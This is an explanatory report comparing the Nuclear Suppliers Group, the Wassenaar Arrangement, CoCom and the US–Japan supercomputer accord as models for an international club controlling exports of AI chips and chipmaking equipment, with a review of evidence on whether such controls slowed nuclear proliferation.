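# Supplier Clubs for AI: The Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Wassenaar Arrangement and Control of Computing Power

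## What is a supplier club, and what could one control in AI?

A supplier club is a group of states that hold a technology and coordinate their refusals to sell it, without needing every other state to join. Governments have used such clubs since the 1970s to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, and later of chemical and biological weapons, missiles and advanced conventional arms. The members agree on which goods are sensitive and on the grounds for refusing a sale, and each member applies the agreement through its own laws and customs officers. Some writers on AI policy have suggested that the few states whose firms make the chips used for advanced AI could form a similar club.

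Four such clubs exist, and a June 2026 backgrounder from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes what each covers. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed in 1975, coordinates exports of nuclear materials, equipment and technology. The Australia Group, formed in 1985, covers goods that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The Missile Technology Control Regime, formed in 1987, covers missiles and uncrewed aircraft that can deliver weapons of mass destruction. The Wassenaar Arrangement, formed in 1996, covers conventional arms and civilian goods that also have military uses. All four are informal and work by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

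### Clubs, treaties, embargoes and national controls

A universal treaty is meant for every state to sign, and it binds the signatories in international law. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, for example, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. Members of a supplier club can refuse a sale without any promise or consent from the buyer, and their commitments to one another are political rather than legal. But the club needs the suppliers to be members, because a refusal has little effect on a buyer who can get the same good from a state outside it.

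In an embargo or trade sanction, a government stops trading with a particular state or company to make it change a specific behaviour. SIPRI distinguishes these from export controls, which traditionally apply to all recipients and serve shared security goals. The distinction has become less clear in practice. Since 2018, the United States has imposed widening restrictions on advanced chips for China in particular, and since 2023, China has used controls on critical minerals to respond to American measures.

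Both of those are national export controls, which any government may adopt on its own. Officials enforce only national controls, since none of the four clubs has licensing officers or courts. A club helps states coordinate their controls. If a state refuses a sale alone, a foreign competitor may take the order. In a club, the state can expect the competitor's government to know of the refusal and to have a reason to respect it.

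### The working terms of export control

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular buyer. In the European Union, for example, an applicant must tell the authorities who the end-user is, where the item is going and what it is for, according to EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, the official summary of the EU rules. The applicant must also keep records of its exports for five years. An individual licence covers one end-user and lasts for up to two years.

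Officials also follow a review policy, which sets how readily they should grant licences. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American controls on civilian technology, changed its policy on selling Nvidia's H200 to China. The H200 is an AI chip, meaning a data-centre processor for training or running large AI models. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips. Exporters still needed a licence, but their chances of getting one had changed.

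Most goods need no licence. Those that need one are on a control list, which describes them by technical properties such as speed, purity or precision. Many entries are dual-use items, meaning goods, software or know-how with both civilian and military uses. The EU's list ranges from nuclear materials to aerospace and includes electronics, computers and lasers. Its content comes from the four clubs' agreements. Many states outside the clubs use the same lists as a reference.

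No list can name everything a weapons programme could use, so governments add a catch-all control, which depends on the purpose of a sale rather than the item sold. Under EU rules, an unlisted industrial pump still needs a licence if the buyer intends it for a chemical weapon. Unlisted dual-use goods also need one if they are intended for military use in a country under an arms embargo.

Foreigners can acquire know-how without it crossing a border. BIS's *What is a deemed export?* defines a deemed export as the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. If a Chinese citizen on a work visa reads controlled chipmaking specifications in California, or learns them in conversation, American law treats this as an export to China.

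The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to goods that companies make abroad with US technology. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* contains about a dozen versions of the rule, and most apply two tests. The first is whether the item is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or comes from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. The second concerns where the item is going or who will use it. An item that meets both tests is subject to US law even if it never enters the United States.

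If a factory in Taiwan makes an AI chip with American machines and ships it to a data centre in Malaysia, the chip comes under US jurisdiction, even though the buyer, seller and route are all outside the United States, because the version of the rule for advanced computing covers destinations worldwide. Whether the shipment needs a licence is a separate question. An interim rule in force since 19 November 2026 added a licence requirement for AI chips going to Malaysia and four other countries, with an exception for American-owned users, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The version for chipmaking equipment covers only shipments to Macau and to countries under a US arms embargo, of which China is the most important here.

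A related provision exempts partners that have their own controls. A foreign-made product normally comes under US law once controlled American content exceeds a set share of its value, a quarter for most destinations. For certain lithography machines bound for the most advanced chip plants, BIS removed that threshold, so any controlled American part brings the machine under US law. Machines are exempt if they come from a country that has put the equipment on its own control list, as Japan did in July 2023 and the Netherlands in September 2024.

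### From chip design to trained model

Developers make an AI model from data, algorithms and compute, the computing power that trains and runs it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is the easiest of these to govern. Large installations are hard to hide, a seller can withhold hardware from a particular user, anyone can measure the hardware's performance, and a few firms dominate several steps of its production. Data, algorithms and finished models are files, which people can share without losing their own copy. This contrast is sound but incomplete, because some stages of compute's own supply chain also consist of files.

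Engineers at chip designers such as Nvidia use specialised software to lay out billions of transistors, producing a set of data. A control list can name the software, the blueprints for chips above a certain speed, or the underlying know-how, but officials cannot count any of these at a border. They can control designs indirectly, because a designer without a factory has to send the files to a company that owns one. US rules require factories to presume that certain advanced chips are data-centre AI chips, which brings them under the controls. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule narrowed the ways a factory can rebut that presumption when the designer lacks US approval.

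Lithography machines print a chip's design onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, layer by layer. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light. The machines are about as easy to control as a good can be, because they are enormous, few in number, and dependent on their makers for parts and repairs. A control list can also cover the parts, and even the software licence keys needed to switch a machine on. BIS classifies a key together with the hardware it unlocks, and renewing the key can require the same authorisation as a new sale.

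Fabrication is the whole sequence of etching, depositing and testing that turns wafers into chips. The factory itself doesn't move, so a control list covers its inputs and outputs, which include other chipmaking equipment, special materials, wafers and finished chips. All of these are physical and countable, and the chips that matter for AI are a tiny share of the total. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at Cambridge, summarises an estimate for 2022 in which data-centre AI chips made up under 1% of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. The industry has grown a great deal since then, but because AI chips are such a small share, a control list can leave out phones and games consoles.

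High-bandwidth memory is a stack of memory chips that sits beside the processor and supplies it with data quickly. Without it, an AI chip is idle much of the time. The stacks and processors are made in different factories, so a government can list and count the stacks separately until they are assembled into a finished package. In December 2024, BIS added controls on some of this memory in the same rule that extended its controls on chipmaking equipment.

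A data centre runs thousands of AI chips together, with networking, cooling and a power supply to match. A supplier club can put servers and networking gear on its control list, and inspectors can count the chips in racks and add up their computing power. US rules rate a chip by its total processing performance, which is the trillions of operations it performs each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800.

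The next stage, cloud computing, is harder to control. A cloud service sells the use of chips over a network, so the provider can meter the hours exactly, but nothing crosses a border for customs officers to inspect. BIS took the position in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing capacity fell outside its rules, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The November 2026 rule narrows that position by requiring an export licence for chips if the exporter knows they will go into a data centre supplying more than 12 million units of processing performance (the output of about 760 H200s) to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country.

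The last link in the chain is the trained model. It consists of weights, the numbers produced by training, and anyone with a copy can run it on suitable hardware. A government can put weights on a control list, as the United States did in January 2025, when BIS added a control on the weights of certain advanced models whose developers keep them private. Four months later BIS announced that it would not enforce the wider rule containing this control, and in November 2026 it deleted the entry. Weights cannot usefully be counted, because an outsider cannot tell whether there is one copy or a thousand. US controls also exempt technology and software that anyone can obtain without restriction, so a listing of this kind would not cover a model that its developer posts on the open internet.

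### The compute club and the uranium analogy

The countable goods therefore sit in the middle of the chain, from the lithography machine to the rack of servers, with files at the stages before and after. A compute club would control those goods. The governments with jurisdiction over the main firms, chiefly those of the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, would agree on one control list for AI chips, memory and chipmaking equipment. They would tell one another when they refused an export and set common terms for supplying everyone else. The arrangement assumes that outsiders have no other source. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes, as a caveat to the whole approach, that countries could eventually establish their own chip production.

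The model for this is nuclear export control. Uranium ore is fairly common and the physics of a bomb is widely understood, but enriching uranium takes large, specialised plants, so suppliers who watch the material and the machinery can slow a weapons programme and make it visible. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium", and cites the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Australia Group as precedents. It argues that chips resemble fissile material because they are very hard to make and because the quantity a developer holds largely determines what it can build. For the second point it cites a correlation of over 95% between the compute behind a model and its scores on standard benchmarks. The proposal is aimed at keeping chips from terrorist groups and small pariah states, which is a different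 and smaller undertaking than denying them to a rival great power.

Hendrycks and colleagues liken uranium enrichment to the manufacture of chips, but the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, in its summary of the work by Sastry and colleagues, likens it to the training of a model. If training is the enrichment step, the dangerous product is the model, which can be copied, unlike enriched uranium. The centre finds the number of suppliers more favourable for AI controls than for nuclear ones. Each dual-use product on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in the compute supply chain have only one to three companies.

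The main difference between enriched uranium and AI chips is that chips have far more civilian uses. Enriched uranium's peaceful uses are few, mostly in power stations and research reactors, and its enrichment level roughly separates them from weapons use. Most power reactors run on fuel enriched to below 5%, while weapons need close to 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves write that AI "spans virtually every sector", including finance and healthcare, and a bank, a hospital or an army can use the same H200 without any change to the hardware. A control list can limit a chip's speed or how many chips one buyer may have, but the chip itself has no property that, like enrichment level, separates peaceful buyers from dangerous ones.

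## How do the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Wassenaar Arrangement work?

International controls on nuclear exports began with a gap in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under Article III.2, a member may not supply a state without nuclear weapons with nuclear material, or with equipment "especially designed or prepared" for producing it, unless the material is under safeguards. Safeguards are the inspections and accounting by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. But the treaty doesn't list this equipment. In 1971, supplier states began meeting as a committee in Vienna, under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, to write a list. Exporters that insisted on inspections also did not want to lose orders to those that didn't, and the committee's own history, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026), says it also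 aimed to set conditions of supply "on a basis of fair commercial competition".

The Zangger Committee published its list in September 1974. It became known as the trigger list because exporting anything on it triggers the requirement for safeguards. By then India, which had not joined the treaty, had tested a nuclear device, showing that a state could misuse technology it had received for peaceful purposes. In 1975 the United States and the Soviet Union met in London with Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan to tighten the conditions of supply. The new group could include suppliers outside the treaty, the most important of which was France. It was first called the London Club and later the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

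By 1977 the group had 15 members and an agreed set of guidelines, which the IAEA published in 1978 as information circular INFCIRC/254. The agency distributes the guidelines but doesn't administer them. The group then did almost nothing until 1991, according to its own account in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). It became active again in response to the discovery that Iraq, a treaty member, had been buying dual-use items that were on no nuclear list and using them to build listed items. At a plenary in Warsaw in 1992, the members added a second set of guidelines for dual-use items, a stricter condition on recipients, and a procedure for handling one another's refusals to export.

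### The two nuclear lists

Part 1 of the guidelines covers goods made specifically for nuclear use, such as reactors and plants for enrichment and reprocessing, along with related technology. Part 2 covers dual-use items. The original dual-use list had about 65 entries, according to VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material*.

The trigger list is illustrative, so a government should treat a plant of the same kind as covered even if the list does not describe it exactly. The dual-use list is definitive. Its entries are narrow and technical, because a loosely worded entry on machine tools would cover equipment in many car factories. The members include only items that are both "significant" and "controllable".

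A supplier of Part 1 goods first obtains formal assurances from the recipient's government. The recipient must also protect the material physically and promise not to pass the most sensitive goods to a third country without the supplier's consent. Suppliers should take particular care over enrichment and reprocessing technology, because either can produce the material for a bomb. These conditions also apply to trade between members, most of which lack a complete fuel cycle and are large importers themselves.

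The basic principle of the guidelines for dual-use items, reprinted in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Kazakhstan* (2019), is that suppliers should not authorise a transfer for use in a nuclear explosive or in uninspected fuel-cycle work, or where there is an "unacceptable risk of diversion" to either. Licensing officers should consider, among other things, whether the item suits the stated use, whether the buyer has a record of clandestine purchasing, and whether anyone has already refused the same end-user. Before approving a sale, they should obtain a statement of where and how the buyer will use the item, and an explicit assurance that neither the item nor "any replica thereof" will go into forbidden work. If the buyer's country does not follow the guidelines, they also need a promise to seek the supplier's consent before any resale.

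Since 2004 members have also had a catch-all control for unlisted items meant for a nuclear weapons programme. The controls on technology exempt information in the public domain, as US controls do.

A change to either list has no effect on exporters until governments copy it into law. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) shows that the EU adopted the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list of July 2024 and Wassenaar's list of December 2024 in its November 2025 update. A delay of about a year does little harm with centrifuge parts but would be more serious with AI chips, because a new generation can arrive in that time.

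### Full-scope safeguards

The Zangger Committee's rules require safeguards only on the exported goods. A state outside the treaty can therefore import a reactor, admit inspectors to it, and run an uninspected enrichment plant somewhere else. In 1992 the members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group closed this route for their own exports by making full-scope safeguards "a necessary condition for all significant, new nuclear exports" to states without nuclear weapons. Under full-scope safeguards, the IAEA inspects all the nuclear material in a state.

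Most countries already accept such inspections as members of the treaty, so in practice the condition affects the few that stayed out, chiefly India, Israel and Pakistan. In 1995 the treaty's members endorsed the same condition for new supply arrangements. Most of them buy nuclear technology rather than sell it, so a rule that the suppliers had written for themselves gained the support of many of the states subject to it.

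Full-scope safeguards are necessary but not sufficient for a sale of trigger-list goods. Under a principle the group adopted in 1994, the exporter must also be satisfied that the transfer will not contribute to proliferation. Iraq had shown the need for this by seeking nuclear weapons while under full-scope safeguards. For dual-use items, licensing officers treat a safeguards agreement as only one factor, so a factory in a state without full-scope safeguards can still buy a listed machine tool for ordinary industrial work.

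The members made one large exception, agreeing in 2008 to allow nuclear exports to India although it had nuclear weapons and kept part of its programme closed to inspectors. In return, India had promised to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones, put the civilian ones under safeguards, continue its moratorium on testing, and tighten its export controls. The members accepted these promises in place of the general condition. The exports may go only to the inspected civilian facilities, so for India safeguards are again required where the exports go rather than across the whole nuclear programme.

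### Refusals and the duty to consult

A member that refuses a licence informs the others through a denial notification. Under the no-undercut rule in the 1992 procedures for dual-use items, a member must consult the one that issued the notice before approving a transfer it has refused, but may still approve the transfer afterwards. This wording comes from the group's account of what it decided in Warsaw. The published guidelines are vaguer, and only call on suppliers to exchange information and consult "as necessary and appropriate".

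Each government still makes its own licensing decisions. The IAEA's 2026 circular states that the group takes no collective decisions on applications and has no mechanism for limiting supply. It also describes refusals as rare, and almost all have concerned states with uninspected nuclear programmes.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group has no formal secretariat or general budget. Japan's mission in Vienna distributes the documents, the United States runs the information-sharing system, and Germany hosts the website. The members meet once a year in a plenary, and a consultative group meets in between. Every decision needs consensus, including the admission of new members. There are 48 participating governments, including Russia from the beginning and China since 2004. When considering a new member, the group looks at whether it can supply listed goods or lies on a transit route for them, whether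 it follows the guidelines and has the laws to enforce them, and whether it belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty or an equivalent agreement. India, Israel, Pakistan and three other states are outside the group but have declared that they follow its guidelines, which gives them no rights in it.

### From CoCom to Wassenaar

The Wassenaar Arrangement succeeded CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, through which the United States and its allies withheld strategic goods from communist states during the Cold War. CoCom had no founding treaty, but a member that wanted to sell a listed item to the Soviet Union had to ask the committee, and any other member could block the sale.

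After the Cold War, CoCom's 17 members no longer had an agreed target. According to the official history in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015), they decided in November 1993 to end CoCom and closed it on 31 March 1994, but kept applying its control lists nationally while they negotiated a successor. They brought Russia and several of its former allies into the negotiations in September 1995. In December, at Wassenaar in the Netherlands, 28 states agreed to establish the new arrangement. The first plenary ended without consensus in April 1996. In July, 33 founding members approved the Initial Elements, which still contains the arrangement's rules.

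Wassenaar's founders dropped CoCom's veto over exports because, with Russia as a member, it would have let Moscow and Washington block each other's sales. Under the Initial Elements, the arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states", and the decision to approve or refuse a transfer is each member's "sole responsibility". The stated aim is to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of arms, mostly by making transfers visible to other members. The arrangement has no equivalent of full-scope safeguards, so a buyer's government does not have to sign or accept anything in particular.

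Wassenaar has a Munitions List, with 22 categories of military goods, and a list of dual-use goods and technologies. The dual-use list includes a Sensitive List, part of which is a Very Sensitive List. Members promise "extreme vigilance" for the very sensitive items, but each decides what that means. The American government page *The Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies* explains that the United States, for instance, withdrew several licence exemptions for these items, with some exceptions for the European Union, Japan and Canada. Members undertake to control everything on the lists, though Russia and Ukraine said in a footnote that they regard the dual-use list as a reference for selecting dual-use goods.

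How members report a refused export depends on the item's tier. They report refusals of ordinary dual-use items twice a year, as totals, and refusals of sensitive items individually, preferably within 30 days and no later than 60. These rules cover only sales to non-members, so members need not report refusing a sale to a company in another member state. According to the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, a few members consistently refused to take full part in the dual-use information exchanges in the early years, although participation reportedly improved later.

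The Wassenaar Arrangement has a small secretariat in Vienna and 42 members. Only India has joined since 2015. Russia is a member, but China and Taiwan are not. Taiwan is also outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group. A candidate should make or export arms or industrial equipment, follow the other regimes' rules, and have effective export controls. Members admit countries and change the control lists by consensus.

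The plenary of 3–4 December 2025 gives an idea of what Wassenaar's members can still agree on. They revised entries on lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, and removed some temperature sensors and underwater vision systems that they no longer considered militarily significant. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists no changes to controls on chips or chipmaking equipment. SIPRI describes all four clubs' updates that year as incremental, and notes that the war between Russia and Ukraine was still affecting their work. Wassenaar's members scheduled their next plenary for December 2026, the arrangement's thirtieth anniversary, and had published no outcome from it by 5 December.

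### One machine tool, two sets of rules

Suppose states A and B belong to both clubs, and a precision machine tool is on both dual-use lists. State A refuses to license the tool for a company in a country outside both clubs. The company then applies to state B.

In the Nuclear Suppliers Group, if A refuses the sale because it fears that the company would make parts for an uninspected enrichment plant, it sends the other members a denial notification. The public documents set no deadline for sending this notice, so B might receive the company's application first. Once B has the notice, it must consult A before approving the sale. A can then explain its reasons and may share intelligence that B did not have.

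B decides whether to sell the tool. If A persuades it to refuse, the company has to find a supplier outside the group or one willing to ignore the notice. If not, B can collect the end-user's statement and assurance and make the sale. B would then be undercutting A, but it wouldn't be breaking the no-undercut rule, because it consulted A first. If B sold without consulting, it would break a political commitment, but the published rules set no penalty for that. A could protest or raise the matter at the next meeting, but any collective response would need consensus, and therefore B's consent.

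Now suppose A refused for a reason that falls under Wassenaar, such as a fear that the tool would go to an artillery factory. If the tool is only on the ordinary dual-use list, A includes the refusal in its twice-yearly totals. The suggested contents are the destination country, the item, the number of licences and units, and the reason. They don't include the company's name, so B may never learn that A turned this buyer away. If B sells, it has no duty to tell A.

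If the tool is on the Sensitive List, A sends an individual notice naming the buyer and the end-user. B still doesn't have to consult A before approving the licence. If A refused an "essentially identical transaction" in the previous three years, B has to notify all the other members, but only after it approves the licence, preferably within 30 days and at most within 60. This duty may not apply if the model is somewhat different or the buyer is a front company.

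The deadlines also allow one government to undercut another by accident. If A refuses a sale on 1 March, it has until 30 April to tell the others. B, unaware of the refusal, may approve the sale on 1 April and then has until 31 May to report it. A could learn of the sale three months after refusing it, with the machine already installed, even though both governments met every deadline. In contrasting Wassenaar with CoCom, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, points out that Wassenaar has no no-undercut rule.

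Under CoCom, B would have needed the committee's approval before selling to a buyer in the Soviet bloc, and A could have blocked that approval.

| | CoCom | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | None; no treaty | None; members apply the guidelines through national law | None; members apply the rules through national law |
| Veto over exports | Yes, for listed goods going to communist states | No | No |
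| No-undercut rule | Yes, backed by the veto | Yes for dual-use items, as a duty to consult before approving | No; members report undercuts afterwards, for sensitive items only |
| Condition on recipients | None that would lift the controls; they depended on the destination | Full-scope safeguards for trigger-list goods, with an exception for India; end-user assurances for dual-use items | No common condition; each member sets its own |
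| Admission | No published criteria; 17 members at the end | By consensus, with published criteria; 48 members | By consensus, with published criteria; 42 members |
| Expulsion | No published procedure | No published procedure | No published procedure |

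## Did earlier clubs slow the spread of the technologies they controlled?

Ten states have built nuclear weapons, and one of them, South Africa, gave them up. In the early Cold War, many people expected far more states to build them. The Nuclear Suppliers Group may have helped keep the number low, but it is hard to say how much, because it changed the market for every buyer at once and nobody can observe the same decades without it. Comparing a regime's members with outsiders doesn't solve the problem. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that governments choose whether to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and some joined gladly because they had never wanted the bomb.

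Researchers have therefore studied narrower questions: whether foreign help makes a state more likely to build a nuclear weapon, whether states can build one without that help, and whether fewer states succeeded after suppliers began to coordinate.

### Does foreign help lead to the bomb?

*Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) follows 156 countries from 1945 to 2000. It counts twelve of them as having received sensitive assistance, meaning that another state helped them design a weapon, gave them a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or helped them build an enrichment or reprocessing plant. It then uses a hazard model to estimate how such help changes the chance that a country without the bomb will acquire it in a given year.

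After controlling for wealth, industry, rivalries and alliances, Kroenig estimated that sensitive nuclear assistance raised a country's chance of acquiring nuclear weapons by 711%, or about eightfold. Among the 18 countries that had weapons programmes, the increase was 338%. Recipients are much more likely than other countries to have a long-standing rival, so Kroenig also matched them with similar countries that got no help. This raised the estimated increase to more than 1,200%.

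These percentages rest on very few cases. Nine countries acquired nuclear weapons in the period, and six of them did so without sensitive assistance. The result held when Kroenig dropped each of the other three, Israel, China and Pakistan, in turn. The measure records only whether a country received assistance, so French reprocessing aid to Egypt counts the same as the reactor, reprocessing plant and weapon design that France gave Israel. Industrial capacity, which no supplier club can withhold, also mattered more than assistance did. A country that made its own steel and could generate over 5,000 megawatts of electricity was about thirty times as likely to acquire nuclear weapons as a similar country that fell short of that capacity.

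The dates of the transfers Kroenig lists offer some evidence of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's effect, although he did not set out to test it. Eight of the twelve recipients first got help in 1975 or later, after the suppliers had begun meeting in London. France, Italy and West Germany, all early members, supplied Taiwan, Iraq, Brazil and Egypt between 1975 and 1980. The list shows no member starting to help a new country after 1980. The last four recipients, Iran, Algeria, Libya and North Korea, got their help from China or Pakistan, which were then outside the group. This pattern fits a club that gradually disciplined its members but had no control over outsiders, though it would look the same if Western governments had become less willing to supply the technology for other reasons.

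Kroenig leaves out ordinary civilian cooperation, such as training scientists or building power reactors, as less relevant to weapons. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, disagrees. Using more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000, Fuhrmann finds that countries receiving even this kind of help are more likely to start a weapons programme and to complete it, especially if they face a security threat. Kroenig and other scholars replied to the article in a published *Correspondence* (2010). The dispute affects how long a control list should be. If Kroenig is right, suppliers can concentrate on a few sensitive plants and sell reactors under inspection, roughly as the Nuclear Suppliers Group does, but those sales also carry a risk if Fuhrmann is right.

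*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) gives some evidence against the broader claim. It finds that countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to seek nuclear weapons, or to get them once they had a weapons programme. Miller argues that a civilian programme makes weapons work technically easier but politically harder, because foreign intelligence agencies watch the reactors and purchases and the country has more to lose from sanctions. The two findings don't directly contradict each other, because an agreement is not the same as a working energy programme. But if Miller is right, a supplier that refuses to sell gives up influence it could have had over the buyer.

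Kaplow (2024), in *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation*, criticizes most of the literature for treating the causes of proliferation as constant over the whole nuclear age, although nuclear technology has become easier to obtain. All these studies share this weakness, so an average from 1945 to 2000 may be a poor guide to what a refusal to supply achieves today.

### Can states manage without help?

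The most direct challenge to supply controls comes from research on the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder that separates the uranium isotope used in weapons from the heavier, more common one. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argues that nearly all states could now build the basic design of the 1960s without foreign assistance or materials that export controls can cover. Kemp examined the history of centrifuges in twenty countries and formerly secret American and British government studies. In an MIT News interview, *3 Questions*, Kemp adds that the research covered 21 programmes and included conversations with technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran. Kemp concludes that technology was once a barrier but slowly ceased to be one in the 1970s and 1980s.

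Summaries of the study give slightly different totals. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, a commentary by Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, says that 13 of the 20 states that built enrichment facilities did so without outside help. Either count is a majority. An early study for the US Atomic Energy Commission had given American officials some warning of this. It found that even a relatively underdeveloped country could secretly build a centrifuge plant, though it would need foreign help to do so quickly (National Security Archive, *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation Risk*).

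Kemp's evidence is about capability. Italy and Sweden both developed centrifuges but never built a bomb, so the studies of weapons acquisition would count them as non-events. The sample also includes only programmes that existed, so it would miss any government that export controls discouraged from starting one. Kemp doesn't want to abolish the controls, which still restrict high-performance centrifuges and other routes to the bomb. The controls can also add to the difficulties of governments that manage research badly, such as Libya's and possibly Iraq's.

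Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, uses Kemp's own figures to judge controls more favorably. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan stole centrifuge plans from the European company Urenco and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The plans were incomplete and described a complicated design that Urenco had already abandoned. Importing the design seems to have slowed Pakistan, which took six years to complete its version, while countries developing a simpler centrifuge on their own took two years on average.

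Khan's customers inherited the same problems, and because they all used the same parts, intelligence agencies learned what to look for. In 2003 American and British agencies tracked a shipment from the factory and had it intercepted on its way to Libya. Montgomery regards the spread of these centrifuges as, on balance, a success for nonproliferation, which is a generous reading given that North Korea ended up enriching uranium. Still, the process can take a long time. According to *The Gas Centrifuge and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, in Physics Today, Iran's programme had been secretly under way for more than 15 years when the country confirmed in 2003 that it was building two centrifuge plants.

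Kroenig's study also includes Pakistan as a country that became a nuclear power because of foreign help. The accounts are compatible, because Khan's stolen plans were only part of what Pakistan received. In the 1980s China gave it highly enriched uranium, enrichment technology and a weapon design. A blueprint without experienced people was much less useful than help from a government that sent technicians and stayed until the plant worked.

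### Did coordination among suppliers help?

Gheorghe's *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019) comes closest to testing the effect of the club itself. Gheorghe argues that buyers get easier terms when suppliers compete, because a supplier who insists on strict conditions loses the order. Great powers can prevent this by organising the suppliers into a cartel, but only if they aren't competing too intensely with each other. Gheorghe used archives and interviews to identify who supplied each of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment or reprocessing plants.

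India shows how the uncontrolled market worked. In the 1950s, its officials told the United States what the Soviet Union was offering and told Britain about their talks with France. Britain transferred a research reactor design in 1955, and Canada and the United States agreed to supply a larger reactor in 1956. India's reprocessing plant also used American technology. India refused to put the imported facilities under international safeguards, produced its first plutonium in 1964, and used plutonium from the Canadian reactor in its 1974 nuclear test.

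Sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants fell steeply after 1975, when the superpowers began working together on the Nuclear Suppliers Group. By Gheorghe's count, seven states acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974, two between 1975 and 1990, and one between 1991 and 2014. The first seven include the United States and the Soviet Union, which later organised the group. Without those two, the rate fell only slightly, from one new nuclear state every six years before 1975 to one every eight years between 1975 and 1990, and dropped clearly after the Cold War.

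Gheorghe also counts sales of whole facilities, not components, so Khan's shipments of centrifuge parts hardly affect the count. A description of Gheorghe's later book, *Market of Doom*, says that supplier discipline blocked latecomers such as Brazil and Iraq, but Kroenig's list of recipients includes both countries, with first transfers to Brazil in 1979 and to Iraq in 1976.

Early (2020), in *Article Review 136*, offers other explanations for the decline in nuclear sales and proliferation. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, nuclear-weapon-free zones and a 2004 Security Council resolution requiring export controls all developed in the same decades. Suppliers may also have learned from India's 1974 test what was unsafe to sell, and so would have become more careful even without a cartel. Early suggests testing these explanations against Gheorghe's prediction that sales and proliferation will increase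 again as several great powers come to compete. If they don't, the treaties and what suppliers learned from India's test probably explain more of the decline.

### CoCom and Soviet computers

One might expect CoCom's effects to be easier to see than the nuclear club's, because it had a clearer target and a veto over sales. The Soviet Union did fall behind in computing. In the late 1960s its government decided to copy the System/360, which IBM had announced in 1964, and the first copies appeared around 1972. By the 1980s, Western estimates of the lag ranged from five to fifteen years, depending on the type of machine.

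It is uncertain how much of this lag was due to CoCom. A country that copies existing machines will be behind their makers even if it can buy whatever it likes. Soviet factories also had trouble making reliable components in quantity, and their managers had little reason to take risks with new products. The embargo plausibly made both copying and component production harder, because it covered finished computers and Western production equipment. But the lag reflects the combined effect of the embargo and the planned economy, and we cannot observe how large it would have been if the Soviet Union had traded freely.

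Estimates of the cost to exporters are firmer, though also incomplete. In 1987 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that American export controls in 1985 had cost the country $9.3 billion, about 0.2% of the economy, and 188,000 jobs. Most of this came from lost sales to buyers in other Western countries, who found American suppliers less attractive because of the licensing rules. The estimate leaves out the costs to other CoCom members.

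### The supercomputer arrangement

The closest precedent for a compute club is the agreement between the United States and Japan to control supercomputer exports jointly. In the mid-1980s nearly all supercomputers came from these two countries. Both governments worried that buyers would use the machines to design nuclear weapons or break codes, but neither wanted to refuse a sale that the other country's companies would then make. The agreement applied even to buyers outside the communist bloc, whom CoCom's embargo didn't cover.

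The controls applied to computers above a performance threshold, set from 1991 at 195 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). This measure adjusted for the length of the numbers a computer worked on, much as today's limits on AI chips do. The conditions of sale depended on the buyer's country. Close allies faced few, while other buyers might have to promise not to use the machine for nuclear or missile work, restrict who could log in, keep records of the programs they ran, block remote access, and let the manufacturer's staff inspect the site. These conditions gave the seller some control after delivery, which an ordinary export licence does not.

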